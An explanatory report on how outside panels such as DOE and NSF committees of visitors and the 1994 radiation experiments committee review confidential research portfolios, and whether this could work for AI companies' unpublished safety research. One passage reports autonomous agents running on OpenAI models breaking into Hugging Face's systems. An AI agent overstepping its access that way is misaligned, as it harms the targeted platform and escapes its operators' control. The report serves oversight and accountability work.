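# Independent external review of confidential research portfolios, and whether it could work for proprietary AI safety research

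## What does an outside panel review, and what do secrecy and short time take away?

In a portfolio review, a panel of outside experts judges a whole set of research projects. The panel assesses the quality of the work, the balance between projects, the gaps, and how honestly the organisation reports its results. Public funders of research in the United States run such reviews routinely. The National Science Foundation (NSF) brings in a "committee of visitors" about every four years for programmes that award grants, according to NSF's *Committees of Visitors*. The Office of Science of the Department of Energy (DOE), which funds national laboratories and large physics facilities, brings one in at least every five years. The visitors read files that they may not discuss outside the committee. In its budget request for 2019, NSF described a typical committee as up to 20 outside experts who meet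 for two or three days.

Companies that build advanced AI systems now have a similar arrangement, in which they study the safety of their own systems and outsiders see only part of that work. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, the makers of Claude and ChatGPT, both agreed that outside evaluators should work inside their companies and report independently. Within weeks the companies and the evaluators were disagreeing over what the evaluators could publish, as Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). Whether the funders' kind of review could work for unpublished AI safety research depends on what a panel looks at, and on how much of that it would miss because of secrecy and short visits.

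### What belongs to a portfolio

DOE Office of Science (2021), in its guidance for committees of visitors, defines the portfolio as every action, whether an award or a refusal, that a programme completed during the review period. The programme also gives the panel a table of the awards it terminated. The panel selects what to read from the inventory, a list of all projects. The charge is the document that sets out the questions the panel must answer and the limits of its task.

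DOE Office of Science (2023) asked a panel to review its high-energy physics facilities over fiscal years 2016 to 2022. The panel had to judge how managers chose and monitored projects, how those choices had affected the breadth, depth and international standing of the whole portfolio, and whether managers were following the priorities of a 2014 strategic plan. That plan's targets gave 20–25% of the high-energy physics budget to construction and more than 40% to research. DOE Office of Science's *Report of the Committee of Visitors* (2024) found that construction had gone far above its target while research had declined, though research recovered to 40% in fiscal year 2023. The panel praised the projects themselves, and a reviewer who examined only one of them would have had no reason to notice that the money for research with the new machines was shrinking while they were being built.

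An inventory also reveals unpublished work. For example, a company that wants approval for a new drug in the United States must report all its mid- and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), including failures. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, compared the FDA's files with journal publications for four newer antidepressants. The files held seven trials of one of these drugs, vilazodone. Journals published the two trials in which it clearly beat placebo, but none of the five in which it did not. Even perfect peer review of the two published papers could have left readers thinking the drug had succeeded in every trial.

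Across all four drugs, the published results matched the FDA's verdict for all 15 positive trials and for 7 of the 15 negative ones. That 47% match for negative trials was an improvement on the 11% for older antidepressants.

Reported results can also change before publication. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases* (2018) covers 105 antidepressant trials, most of which Turner and colleagues also studied. Ten trials that the FDA had not considered positive were presented as positive in journals, because the papers left out unfavourable outcomes or replaced the main outcome with a secondary one. Nobody could have discovered this from the papers alone, so a panel that wants to know whether an organisation's public account is honest needs a complete list of projects and both the internal and published records of each.

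Other kinds of outside scrutiny overlap with portfolio review, and people use the names loosely. Peer review judges one paper or application at a time. According to UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, in its *Review of peer review* (2023), two or three outside experts usually comment on each grant application, and a panel then ranks the applications. This method tends to favour cautious choices, a known weakness that people can see only by looking at many decisions together.

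*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation and audit with AI companies in mind. It defines an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. It defines an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's records, technologies and claims by a qualified party, who then gives assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. An auditor could confirm every claim a company makes without determining whether the company had studied the right questions.

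An incident investigation works backwards from something that went wrong. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, proposes to do this by reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (2026).

### Who takes part, and what each party knows

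A portfolio review involves a commissioning body, the organisation under review, a panel, a secretariat and, at the end, the public. Some of them know much more than others.

The body that commissions the review wants a judgement and writes the panel's charge. DOE Office of Science's *Federal Advisory Committee* explains that the director of the Office of Science works through a standing advisory committee, which assembles the panel. Those commissioning the review know what they want to find out, but they rely on the panel to read the files. The reviewed organisation knows most, because it holds the files and its managers know which projects disappointed them. The panel knows what is in the files it opens, what managers tell it in meetings, and what its members have learned from their own work in the field.

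The secretariat arranges the meeting and supplies the documents. At DOE, the reviewed programme's own staff do this, sometimes with a contractor, so the people who know which projects are weak also prepare much of the panel's reading. This can affect the panel's independence, as can the choice of its members. At an AI company the overlap is greater, because the company usually commissions the review of its own work.

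Panel members at DOE sign a confidentiality statement. Much of what they read is non-public information, which the reviewed organisation shares with reviewers but not with the public. DOE staff may check the draft report for confidential content before the advisory committee discusses it in an open meeting. Removing text from the public version of a document is called redaction. The public gets the report, the charge, the agenda, the list of members and the programme's written response. DOE also expects the panel to state how many files it examined and how it selected them, which helps outsiders judge how far to trust the rest of the report.

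### Three limits and the errors they cause

A panel can lose information when it requests material, when it tries to read that material, and when it reports its findings. Each of these losses needs its own remedy. An extra week does little for a panel that sees only the files its hosts selected, nor does full access help much if the panel has only a few days to read.

Limited access leads reviewers to miss flaws. An advisory committee judged whether NSF was meeting the research goals of its 2006–2011 strategic plan. Its main evidence was 1,147 "highlights", short summaries of funded projects that NSF's own programme officers had written and its managers had approved. The committee could also consult other material, including reports from committees of visitors. If staff write up their successes, a mostly poor portfolio can yield a thousand good summaries just as a mostly sound one can, and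 a committee may reason well about every page without seeing a failed project.

The 2023 DOE charge let the panel pick files at random instead of leaving the choice to managers. But random selection only covers projects listed in the inventory. Reviewers still have the difficult task of confirming that the organisation has left out nothing that matters, which Brundage and colleagues call the "completeness problem".

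When a panel has little time, its judgement is shallow. For the DOE physics review, a chair and ten members met in person for three days in March 2024. That is about 33 person-days for seven fiscal years, or fewer than five per year, although members had also received documents in advance. In April the panel concluded that it had not been able to evaluate fully how the office managed operations at Fermilab, a large particle physics laboratory near Chicago, and it met again in June to learn more. The panel had been promised all programme documentation in its charge, and it attributed the difficulty mainly to scale and complexity.

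A panel in that position is tempted to accept the managers' presentation, or to comment on procedures because they are quicker to check than science. Readers may then mistake a short favourable paragraph for the result of close study. The charge partly guarded against this by requiring the panel to name important issues that it could not properly consider "within the limited timespan". Panels can also manage their limited time by screening in stages, checking many projects briefly and only a few in depth.

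Limits on publication cause a different problem, because outsiders can't check the panel's findings even if they are right. In July 2026 autonomous agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated, and OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report. Reuters reported that the investigators stood by their findings. The investigators also said that they had changed structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. Readers had to trust them on this because only the investigators and OpenAI had seen the removed text.

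The investigators also acknowledged that the risk of deterring companies from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted. Pressure on what reviewers publish can evidently work without a formal veto. Some contracts do give the company a veto, at least over confidential material. One that Reuters saw could stop evaluators from publishing it without the company's consent. OpenAI told Reuters that it did not seek approval over the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

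Limits on access and time can also make each other worse. The METR and Redwood investigators had six days on site, spread over three visits, but received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, so they could not use it during the first two.

### Why organisations keep research secret

Some of this secrecy is plainly justified, such as government restrictions on research that could help an adversary. But secrecy also harms security in some ways. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, found that openness in fundamental research promotes discovery and so improves national security, according to slides from COGR, an association of American research institutions.

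Misuse is a related worry, and a pressing one for AI companies. Brundage and colleagues note that developers already withhold details of how someone might use their systems to pursue chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A public list of a safeguard's weak points would be most useful to the people the safeguard is meant to stop.

Protecting trade secrets is a real commercial concern. Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI fear on-site evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. Secrecy also protects personal data. NSF's *Proposal Review Panels* explains that NSF closes its meetings on grant proposals to the public partly because they involve salaries and other personal information. DOE's panels must keep earlier referees' names and comments confidential. Referees would probably write less frankly if they expected their names to be published.

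The same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence about risk. A person familiar with past dealings between evaluators and AI companies told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. The way a company trained a model is a likely example, because a competitor would like to know it and an investigator may need it to work out why the model misbehaved.

Under the terms OpenAI announced for outside assessors in November 2026, it may withhold information from one of them, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for safety risks. The permitted grounds are "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Apollo's staff must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with employees whom the company has not approved in advance, as Boise State Public Radio's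 *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that employees are the people who tell outsiders what they are missing. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others. All these terms have an honest use, but they would serve equally well a company that merely wanted to avoid criticism, and an outsider cannot tell from the wording alone which is the case.

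Organisations have kept results secret without a legitimate reason. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* (2011), which argues for opening up company data, describes how suicidal thoughts and even suicide attempts among patients on antidepressants were hidden under codes such as "emotional lability" and "treatment failures". Privacy did not require this, because removing the patients' names would have protected them. For AI, Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. Only someone who has read the withheld material can tell whether the secrecy was legitimate, and that person must be free to tell the public at least that much.

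## How have outside panels reviewed confidential government research?

The United States government routinely opens confidential research files to outsiders through committees of visitors. It also did so after a scandal over experiments that exposed people to radiation during the Second World War and the Cold War, often without their knowledge. In January 1994 President Bill Clinton appointed the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments to investigate, and he ordered federal agencies to give it access to their records, including secret ones. The committee also reviewed documents from 125 medical studies of its own time to assess how well the rules of the 1990s protected patients.

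### Closed files and open debate

NSF used committees of visitors before DOE did. Outsiders had long reviewed DOE's national laboratories, but nobody had reviewed its research programmes quite as NSF's visitors did. The Basic Energy Sciences Advisory Committee (2002) attributed this partly to how much the programmes differed from one another. The committee convened the first such panel in its field to review DOE's chemical sciences research.

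The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs the outside committees that advise federal agencies. The DOE Office of Science explains in its current guidance that the act does not cover committees of visitors because they report to a standing advisory committee rather than to the agency. They can therefore meet in private and without public notice. The standing committee discusses their report in public and may change it before accepting it. Until that public meeting, the chair of the committee of visitors may send the draft only to the standing committee's chair. The standing committee's other members can see the draft early only if the public can too.

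Under this arrangement, people who have read confidential files can speak frankly among themselves but must still defend their conclusions at a public meeting. The drawback is that most people at that meeting have not read the files. DOE requires only one member of the standing committee to sit on the panel, although it recommends that committee members make up a quarter of it.

Visitors also work under their own names. NSF promises, on the form its reviewers sign, to keep their identities confidential, except for members of committees of visitors. Anyone can also inspect and copy the committees' records, according to NSF's description of the reviews.

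The files behind a report stay closed, even to powerful people. Lamar Smith, then chair of the US House science committee, once asked NSF for the referees' reviews of five social science grants that his committee doubted. NSF refused, citing confidentiality, and offered to explain why it had funded the projects, according to The Scientist's *NSF Refuses to Hand Over Reviews*. DOE's visitors do see such reviews, so they can check whether a programme followed its referees' advice, which an outsider with only the programme's explanation cannot do.

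### What visitors read in a few days

The chair must give the panel background material at least a month before the review. The visit starts with presentations from the programme's leaders. The panel can then split into small groups, each examining one part of the programme and questioning its managers. The DOE Office of Science suggests setting aside time for drafting during the visit, and the chair may brief the programme on preliminary findings before leaving.

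DOE may give visitors access to every decision of the period in its electronic grants system. Or visitors may start with a representative sample of awards and refusals, then use complete lists of proposals to choose more files and check whether the sample is representative. The Basic Energy Sciences Advisory Committee (2004) had already allowed this kind of choice when it told the chair of a panel on chemistry, geoscience and bioscience that the panel could examine any files from the three fiscal years under review, for both university and laboratory projects.

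Laboratory work is nonetheless harder to follow than university grants. Visitors can read interim reports on grants in the electronic system, but they have to ask for interim information on laboratory awards. Programme staff may also have to upload some information about laboratory reviews separately. A panel that does not know what to ask for could therefore learn less about DOE's own laboratories than about the universities DOE funds.

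Panels can also miss some years of decisions. According to DOE Office of Science's *Committees of Visitors (ARCHIVE)*, an older description of the reviews, a panel usually covers three years of decisions, but panels may be up to five years apart, so two years of decisions could go unreviewed. Under the current guidance, each panel considers every decision completed since the previous panel.

In its report template, DOE suggests points for the panel to consider. The procedural points are whether each proposal had enough qualified referees, how long decisions took, and whether the file explains the recommendation. Others concern the portfolio, such as how far the programme supports risky or interdisciplinary work, whether it brings in new investigators, and how significant the science is. Panel members can settle many of the procedural points by reading a file, but judging the significance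 of a whole portfolio depends much more on their prior knowledge of the field.

Most of the material records decisions and reported results, including calls for proposals, research summaries, lists of awards and refusals, and examples of results that grant holders have reported. DOE's examples of what panels receive include no raw data, laboratory notebooks or computer code. Visitors can find that a project was funded fairly and looks worthwhile, yet miss an error in its data. It may be reasonable for a funder to leave such errors to journals and other scientists, who will test much of the work later, but nobody outside can test research that stays unpublished.

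NSF appears to have narrowed what it asks outside panels to review. In 2004 it asked them to judge both how programmes operated and how the results of funded research had served the agency's goals. Its current description of the reviews mentions programme operations and the technical and managerial aspects of decisions on proposals, but not results. A panel that doesn't assess results could approve of a programme that chose its projects carefully but learned little from them.

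### DOE's studies of radiation and health

In the late 1970s, long before DOE had committees of visitors, the official in charge of its environmental work asked the National Academy of Sciences to review all of the department's research on how low levels of radiation affect people. In its *Proposal for the Review and Evaluation of the Research and Development Program*, the academy planned to examine the studies' methods, scientific quality and objectivity, DOE's own peer review, and the level of funding. It also planned to judge whether the programme as a whole was adequate to protect DOE's employees.

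Outsiders would want a review of a company's safety research to do something similar to that last task. DOE was paying for research into risks that its own workers faced, so the studies could all be sound and still fall short if none examined an important danger. The academy's attention to objectivity made sense for the same reason.

Several reviews of this research followed. A committee of the National Research Council, which carries out studies for the academy, reviewed research on low doses, and in 1984 a subcommittee of one of DOE's advisory committees reviewed DOE's epidemiology, the study of disease in groups of people. But Physicians for Social Responsibility, a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, objected that nobody had ever publicly released an overall evaluation of DOE's epidemiological record. In 1988 it set out to produce one, and its task force looked at DOE-sponsored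 studies published over several decades.

The group opposed the nuclear weapons programme, so its complaint should be read with some caution. Still, expert reviews evidently did not end the public argument over whether DOE's research could be trusted. A review by outsiders who relied on published studies could not show what the department had left unpublished.

### The radiation committee's search for records

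Clinton's committee had far more time and authority than a committee of visitors. Its fourteen members were private citizens, according to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report*. Thirteen were experts in fields such as bioethics, nuclear medicine, public health, history and law, and one represented the general public. Ruth Faden, a professor of biomedical ethics at Johns Hopkins University, chaired the committee.

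Clinton asked the members to uncover the history of government-sponsored radiation experiments on people between 1944 and 1974, and to examine cases in which the government had deliberately released radiation into the environment for research. They also had to decide which ethical and scientific standards applied and recommend ways to prevent any wrongdoing from recurring. They held sixteen public meetings between April 1994 and July 1995, heard more than 200 witnesses and interviewed dozens of professionals who knew about the experiments.

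The president directed every agency involved to provide any document that might help, wherever it was and even if it was still secret. But agencies had forgotten where many important records were. Some were in collections with no obvious link to radiation experiments, and others had apparently been lost or destroyed.

Unlike a committee of visitors, which starts with a list of projects from its hosts, the radiation committee had to make its own inventory. With help from hundreds of officials and agency staff, it retrieved and reviewed hundreds of thousands of documents, some of the most important of which the government declassified at the committee's request. The committee identified nearly 4,000 experiments from these documents. For the great majority, it found only fragments of information, usually without the subjects' names or the doses they had received.

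The committee could not review them all, which it blamed more on a lack of information than on a lack of time. It chose case studies in eight categories, including experiments with plutonium, research on prisoners and the exposure of uranium miners, based partly on which records had survived. It studied research on children partly because radiation poses a greater risk to them than to adults, and partly because they were the only vulnerable subjects it could easily identify. Researchers of the period rarely recorded sex, ethnicity or social class.

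Cases chosen in this way can show that something happened, and often how, but not how common it was. The committee used its inventory for the wider picture. Most of the experiments it identified involved small amounts of radioactive tracer, a substance that doctors follow through the body, and the doses were probably similar to those used in the 1990s. Most of the tracer studies involved adults and were unlikely to have harmed them. But in some studies of children, the exposure raised the lifetime risk of thyroid cancer by an amount that the committee thought would be unacceptable by the standards of the 1990s.

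### What secret records added

Access to the records revealed that some programmes were larger than previously known. The charter of the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments named thirteen deliberate releases of radiation, but the committee concluded that the government had carried out several hundred, generally to test weapons or equipment or to study how radiation spread. Where researchers had reconstructed the doses, the committee thought it unlikely that these releases alone had directly harmed members of the public.

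Experiments at the University of Cincinnati, in which doctors irradiated the whole bodies of sick patients, were already notorious. The committee also learned from the records that they were the last in a series, running from the Second World War to the early 1970s, in which the government sought data for its nuclear weapons work from patients undergoing this treatment. Investigators who looked only at Cincinnati could have blamed its doctors and missed the government's part in the series.

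In other cases the government knew about a danger and did too little. It studied uranium miners who were breathing radon, a radioactive gas, at levels well above those known to be hazardous, but it did not require better ventilation or warn the miners adequately. At least several hundred of them died of lung cancer.

The committee also found that officials had kept information about human experiments secret because they worried about embarrassment, legal liability and public misunderstanding that might endanger government programmes. In a few cases, this secrecy denied subjects or their families the chance to seek redress. An outsider could have suspected these motives, but the committee had evidence of them from internal discussions.

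Even when the government had good national security reasons to hide a programme, it often failed to create or keep adequate records, which caused trouble later. The committee recommended that an independent panel of outside experts and citizens, all with security clearances, should approve any secret research on people before it began. It made a similar recommendation for secret releases of hazardous substances, and it wanted the government to keep records so that the public could eventually get a proper account.

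### What the papers of 125 studies revealed

For its Research Proposal Review Project, the committee turned from history to research that the federal government was then sponsoring. It reviewed 125 proposals from institutions around the country, some involving radiation and others not. For each proposal, it read the documents, including consent forms, that were available to the institution's review board, the local ethics committee that must approve research on people.

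The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments assessed a sample of 125 studies for the risk they posed to subjects and the seriousness of any ethical concerns. According to its *ACHRE Report*, about 40% of the studies appeared to pose no more than minimal risk, and most of these raised minor concerns or none. Almost half of the riskier studies raised moderate or serious concerns. That works out to roughly 35 of about 75 riskier studies, or more than a quarter of the whole sample.

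Jay Katz, a member of the committee, separately reviewed proposals for informed consent alone and had serious concerns about half of the riskier ones he read. The committee reached a similar figure, but it also counted moderate concerns and considered other ethical questions, so Katz seems to have been the stricter judge. His review supports the view that consent was a real problem, but it does not show that two careful readers would give each study the same grade.

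Some of the most serious concerns were about consent forms for patients with little hope of recovery. Some forms seemed to overstate the likely benefit, given the research plan. In a few Phase I studies, the earliest trials of a treatment in people, any suggestion that patients would benefit was questionable. Some forms also included too little about how taking part might affect a patient's quality of life. Local review boards had approved all of these forms.

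By reading many studies together, the committee also found a pattern in who took part. More than half of the studies excluded pregnant women, and some apparently excluded women merely because they might become pregnant. Any one researcher might have had a good reason for such exclusions, but the committee was disturbed to find women excluded over a possible pregnancy in research that had often begun after national policy called for including women.

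Protections in radiation research looked no worse than those in other research. The committee thought they might even be better, perhaps because some radiation studies also had to satisfy a radiation safety committee.

### What the missing information left open

The review relied entirely on documents, and the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments warned that this could mislead it. Further information might have cleared some of the studies that worried the committee, and others that looked sound on paper might have had problems it could not detect. For example, a doctor might have explained the risks well in conversation even though the consent form was poor, or the reverse.

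The committee could draw firmer conclusions about the paperwork. Local boards often received too little information about a study's scientific merit, whether people took part voluntarily, and how researchers chose them. The committee sometimes could not easily tell whether a study was scientifically worthwhile. Missing information about scientific merit was a serious problem where the local board provided the only peer review, as sometimes happened with research that had no federal funding. Missing information could therefore count as a fault in oversight, even when nobody could tell whether the research was faulty.

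The committee also interviewed nearly 1,900 patients in hospitals and clinics, including some who were or had been research subjects. It found little evidence that researchers had pressured patients to take part, but some seriously ill patients appeared to have unrealistic hopes of benefiting. These patients were not from the 125 projects the committee had read about. The interviews made the concern about misleading consent forms more plausible, but they could not show whether patients in any particular study had misunderstood its form.

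Portfolio reviewers could avoid this problem by interviewing people from the same projects whose files they read. They would also have to sample those projects in a way that let them generalise.

### Access, choice and follow-up compared

The table compares a DOE committee of visitors with the two parts of the radiation committee's work.

| | DOE committee of visitors | Radiation committee on 1944–1974 | Radiation committee on current proposals |
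|---|---|---|---|
| How it got documents | DOE's guidance promises access to files on completed decisions | The president ordered agencies to provide any useful document, secret or not | It used papers available to local review boards |
| How it chose what to study | Members can open any file or start from a sample | The committee chose case studies after building its own inventory | The committee examined 125 proposals |
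| Who dealt with its recommendations | The programme replies in writing and the next panel can check | A cabinet-level group considered them and the government published a response | The same group and response |

Only the radiation committee had an order from someone with power over the agencies that held the records. Committees of visitors have only a promise of access, and DOE's guidance contains no procedure for when a programme refuses a panel's request. The panel could note the refusal in its report or complain to the standing committee.

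The two kinds of panel also had different arrangements for following up their work. At DOE, the head of the reviewed programme normally has 30 working days to prepare a reply after the standing committee accepts a report. A senior official approves the reply, and the DOE Office of Science publishes it beside the report. The reply template places each recommendation next to the programme's response, which makes it hard to ignore one without readers noticing. Programmes can choose whether to give dates for the changes they promise.

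The next panel receives the earlier report and reply, and may investigate what the programme did. Some of its members may have served on the previous panel and can remember what it meant. This is a real check, but it can be slow. DOE once required a review at least every three years, according to DOE Office of Science's *Committee of Visitors Reviews*, and now allows up to five. Between reviews, outsiders mostly have to rely on what the department tells them. When DOE Office of Science (2015) requested a review of its computer networking research, it said its computing office had already made changes in response to an earlier panel and cited the published action plan. The next panel would be the first outsiders able to check such a claim against the files.

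The radiation committee delivered its recommendations to a group that included the secretaries of defence and energy and the director of central intelligence. Some of these officials led agencies that had sponsored the experiments, or successors to those agencies. The government responded in DOE's *Building Public Trust*, which covers topics including openness in government and the protection of future research subjects. The committee's account of the next steps mentions no later visit to check on the changes. Unlike committees of visitors, which cannot make public the grant files they read, the radiation committee left its complete records, including the database of experiments, to the National Archives so that anyone could re-examine its findings.

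Regular return visits also depend on whether the government keeps its advisory committees. On 15 April 2025, NSF announced that it was abolishing certain committees that the law did not require (NSF's *Advisory Committees*). It abolished twelve and kept five that the law required (Seger, 2025, *NSF Continues Implementation of Executive Orders, Terminates Grants and Committees*). The Trump administration has eliminated 152 advisory committees at science agencies and merged all of DOE's into one, according to Eos' *Trump Terminates Entire National Science Board*.

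DOE has kept committees of visitors under the merged committee, whose members it announced in early 2026. They include leaders from Stanford University and the chipmakers NVIDIA and AMD (Collins, 2026, *Stanford, NVIDIA, AMD Leaders Join DOE Office of Science Advisory Committee*). The committee usually meets two or three times a year. In the committee's charter, DOE's Office of Science estimates that the committee and all its subcommittees cost about $400,000 a year, plus the equivalent of one full-time employee. Panels on fields as different as nuclear physics and environmental science must now present their reports to the same committee, whose members may find it harder to challenge a report in detail than a committee of specialists would have.

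### Do friendly panels go easy on their hosts?

People who know a field well enough to review it often have friends in it, and many depend on the same funders. They may hesitate to criticise a programme's managers, or fear that a harsh report will cut their own field's budget. If so, a visiting panel will rarely report the serious faults it sees.

Under DOE's rules, the head of the programme under review is consulted on the choice of the panel's chair, and the chair may consult the programme about other members. The DOE Office of Science recommends that at least a quarter of the members receive no direct research support from the programme, so a panel could meet this standard even if three-quarters of its members held the programme's grants.

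Other rules do limit favouritism. Nobody may join a panel while the programme is considering their application. Members may not review files from their own institutions, from projects they have taken part in, or on proposals they refereed. DOE's conflict-of-interest form also warns them about close friendships, former students and supervisors, and anyone they have worked with on a paper or project in the previous four years. These rules keep members from judging particular colleagues, but they do less about loyalty to the programme as a whole, since a scientist with no application pending can still hope to apply next year.

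The tone of a report is poor evidence of how strict the panel was. A panel under the Biological and Environmental Research Advisory Committee (2019) reviewed three years of DOE's climate and environmental research. It thanked the staff for their presentations and their willingness to answer questions, and credited the administrators with work that "made this review possible". A severe panel might be just as polite. The more serious difficulty is that a favourable report can result from either a good programme or a lenient panel.

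Some visiting panels have clearly been willing to criticise. The 2024 panel on DOE's physics facilities, for example, reported the overspending on construction. But overspending against a published target is fairly safe to criticise, because the numbers are plain and no individual scientist's work is at stake.

The radiation committee was much harsher, but we can't infer much from that about how independent or friendly either panel was. The radiation committee investigated events that had already caused a scandal, and many of the people it blamed had left office decades earlier. It also judged the ethics of experiments, whereas committees of visitors mainly judge how managers choose and supervise research.

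Its review of the 125 proposals is a better comparison. Local boards at the institutions doing the research had approved consent forms that outsiders with access to the same documents then found misleading. This suggests that reviewers close to the work can let through problems that outsiders would notice. But the boards may have learned more from talking to the researchers, and there are no known correct answers to show whose judgement was right. The boards were also not committees of visitors. DOE could test its own panels more directly by giving the same files to two of them, one made up of the programme's grant holders and the other of scientists it does not fund.

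## How does staged screening decide what a panel reads?

A panel with a few days to judge more than a hundred projects must leave most of them largely unread. A committee of visitors can open any file, but it may have no good way to tell which ones are worth reading closely. In staged screening, the panel checks every project briefly and then examines a smaller number closely, mostly those that looked suspicious in the first check. Research funders choosing proposals and researchers compiling medical evidence use similar methods, so there is some evidence about where staged screening goes wrong.

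### From the inventory to a reading list

The panel first obtains the inventory and tests whether it is complete, for example by comparing it with records that the organisation keeps for other purposes, such as budgets, timesheets or computing bills. Suppose the inventory has 120 entries, and the panel identifies 40 projects from the computing bills. If only 36 of those 40 appear in the inventory, the inventory probably covers about 90% of the organisation's projects, which implies a total of about 133. This estimate assumes that unlisted projects are as likely as listed ones to appear in the bills, but an organisation that wanted to hide a project could keep it out of both. An inventory compiled honestly can also mislead, for example by combining several studies in one entry or omitting work that staff abandoned after disappointing early results.

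Two panel members then read a short summary of every project without seeing each other's judgements. A fixed form that makes a team state its original question, and whether it later changed that question, leaves less room to omit an awkward result. The panel still relies heavily on the organisation's own account at this stage, and it can miss a flaw that the summary omits or that both readers overlook.

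In *Peer review of health research funding proposals*, Shepherd, Frampton and colleagues mapped the research on grant review. Two of them independently screened each of 1,824 titles and abstracts, and a third helped when they could not agree. The team then checked 198 articles in full and kept 83 studies.

The panel also needs a rule for turning two readers' opinions into one flag. Suppose each reader notices 55% of the flawed projects and wrongly suspects 5% of the sound ones, and their mistakes are unrelated. If either reader can flag a project, the pair misses only the flawed projects that both readers miss, or about 20% (0.45 × 0.45). The screening's sensitivity, the share of flawed projects it catches, is therefore about 80%, and it wrongly flags about 10% of the sound projects. If a flag requires both readers, sensitivity falls to about 30%, but false alarms almost disappear.

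A panel looking for rare but serious faults should usually let either reader flag a project. A false alarm takes some extra reading time, but a flawed project that the panel passes over may never get another review.

Next, the panel adds some projects at random from those that neither reader flagged. It may find flaws that were not apparent from the summaries, and it gets some evidence of how many flawed projects the screening missed. The panel should make the draw itself and refuse substitutions. The main danger is that a small draw will miss the flawed projects by chance and make the screening look better than it was.

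### From the deep read to the findings

A deep read covers a project's data, code and internal discussion as well as its final report. The reader checks whether the data support the conclusion and whether the team left out analyses with unfavorable results. A reader with too little time or the wrong expertise may miss a flaw. A reader who knows that colleagues flagged the project may find fault too readily, so the panel could mix flagged projects with randomly drawn ones and withhold the earlier notes until the reader has formed a first view.

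Interviews with staff work best after the deep read, when the panel knows what to ask. Staff can explain a gap in the records or point to a document the panel did not know about. They can also talk a panel member out of a valid concern, or say little because their manager is in the room.

The panel then checks what it has heard against dated records and, if it can, reruns an important calculation. Agreement between two sources is weaker evidence if both have the same origin. For example, an internal report and an interview with the person who wrote it may repeat the same mistake.

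When readers disagree about whether a flaw is serious, a third person can examine the project or the whole panel can discuss it. Discussion may bring out a fact that someone missed, but a confident member may win over colleagues who were right. To guard against this, members can write down their judgements before they talk, and the panel can record any disagreement that remains.

Finally, the panel writes its findings, which can mislead readers even if every deep read was correct. The panel chose some projects because they looked suspicious, so flaws will be more common among them than in the whole portfolio. The report should therefore give the results for flagged and randomly drawn projects separately.

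### What a panel would find among 120 projects

In an invented example, an organisation has 120 projects, and six have flaws serious enough to overturn their main conclusions. The panel has time to read 20 projects in depth.

Suppose it chooses the 20 at random. Of the 120 projects, 100 are outside the sample, so the chance that the first flawed project is among them is 100/120. If it is, the chance that the second is too is 99/119, and so on to 95/115 for the sixth. Multiplying the six fractions gives a probability of 0.326 that the sample misses all six flawed projects, so the probability that it includes at least one is about 67%.

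A panel can read a flawed project and still miss the flaw. If a deep read spots a flaw 70% of the time, the panel misses one flawed project with probability 0.3, two with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and three with probability 0.027. The sample contains no flawed projects with probability 0.326, one with probability 0.412, two with probability 0.204 and three with probability 0.050. The chance that the panel finds nothing is therefore 0.326 + (0.412 × 0.3) + (0.204 × 0.09) + (0.050 × 0.027), plus a tiny amount for samples with more than three flawed projects. That comes to 0.47, so the chance of finding at least one flaw is 53%.

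Suppose the panel screens summaries first and flags 80% of flawed projects and 10% of sound ones. On average, it flags 4.8 of the 6 flawed projects and 11.4 of the 114 sound ones, for about 16 deep reads. Those reads find 70% of the 4.8 flaws, or about 3.4. Each flawed project has a 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% chance of detection, so the panel has a 1 − 0.44⁶ = 99% chance of finding at least one flaw, with fewer deep reads than the random sample required.

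That result depends on the summaries. If they leave out most of the flaws, so that sensitivity falls to 10%, the panel flags only 0.6 flawed projects on average and finds 0.4 flaws. Each flawed project has a 7% chance of detection, and the chance of finding at least one flaw is 1 − 0.93⁶, or 35%.

| How the panel chooses projects | Average deep reads | Average flaws found | Chance of finding at least one |
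|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 20 | 0.7 | 53% |
| Screening with 80% sensitivity | 16 | 3.4 | 99% |
| Screening with 10% sensitivity | 12 | 0.4 | 35% |
| Screening with 10% sensitivity, then a random draw to make 20 | 20 | 0.7 | 53% |

At 10% sensitivity, the readers flag flawed and sound projects equally often, so the 12 flagged projects are in effect a random sample. The panel has room to read eight more, and choosing those at random brings it back to 53%.

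With good summaries, the panel finds almost no extra flaws by making the draw, but the draw uses only four places that would otherwise stay empty. A panel rarely knows in advance how honest the summaries are, so it should always make the draw.

### Independence, hidden projects and small draws

The screening calculations assume that the chance of catching one flawed project does not depend on whether the panel catches another, and that a deep read is equally likely to spot a flaw in any flawed project, however the panel chose it. Both assumptions could easily fail, for example if one manager edits all the summaries or if several projects share a faulty method that no panel member understands.

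Suppose the summaries have an 80% chance of revealing all six flaws and a 20% chance of revealing none, because an editor has removed every trace of them. Average sensitivity is still 80%, and the panel still finds 3.4 flaws on average. But its chance of finding at least one drops from 99% to 80%, because one editor can now hide all six from the screening.

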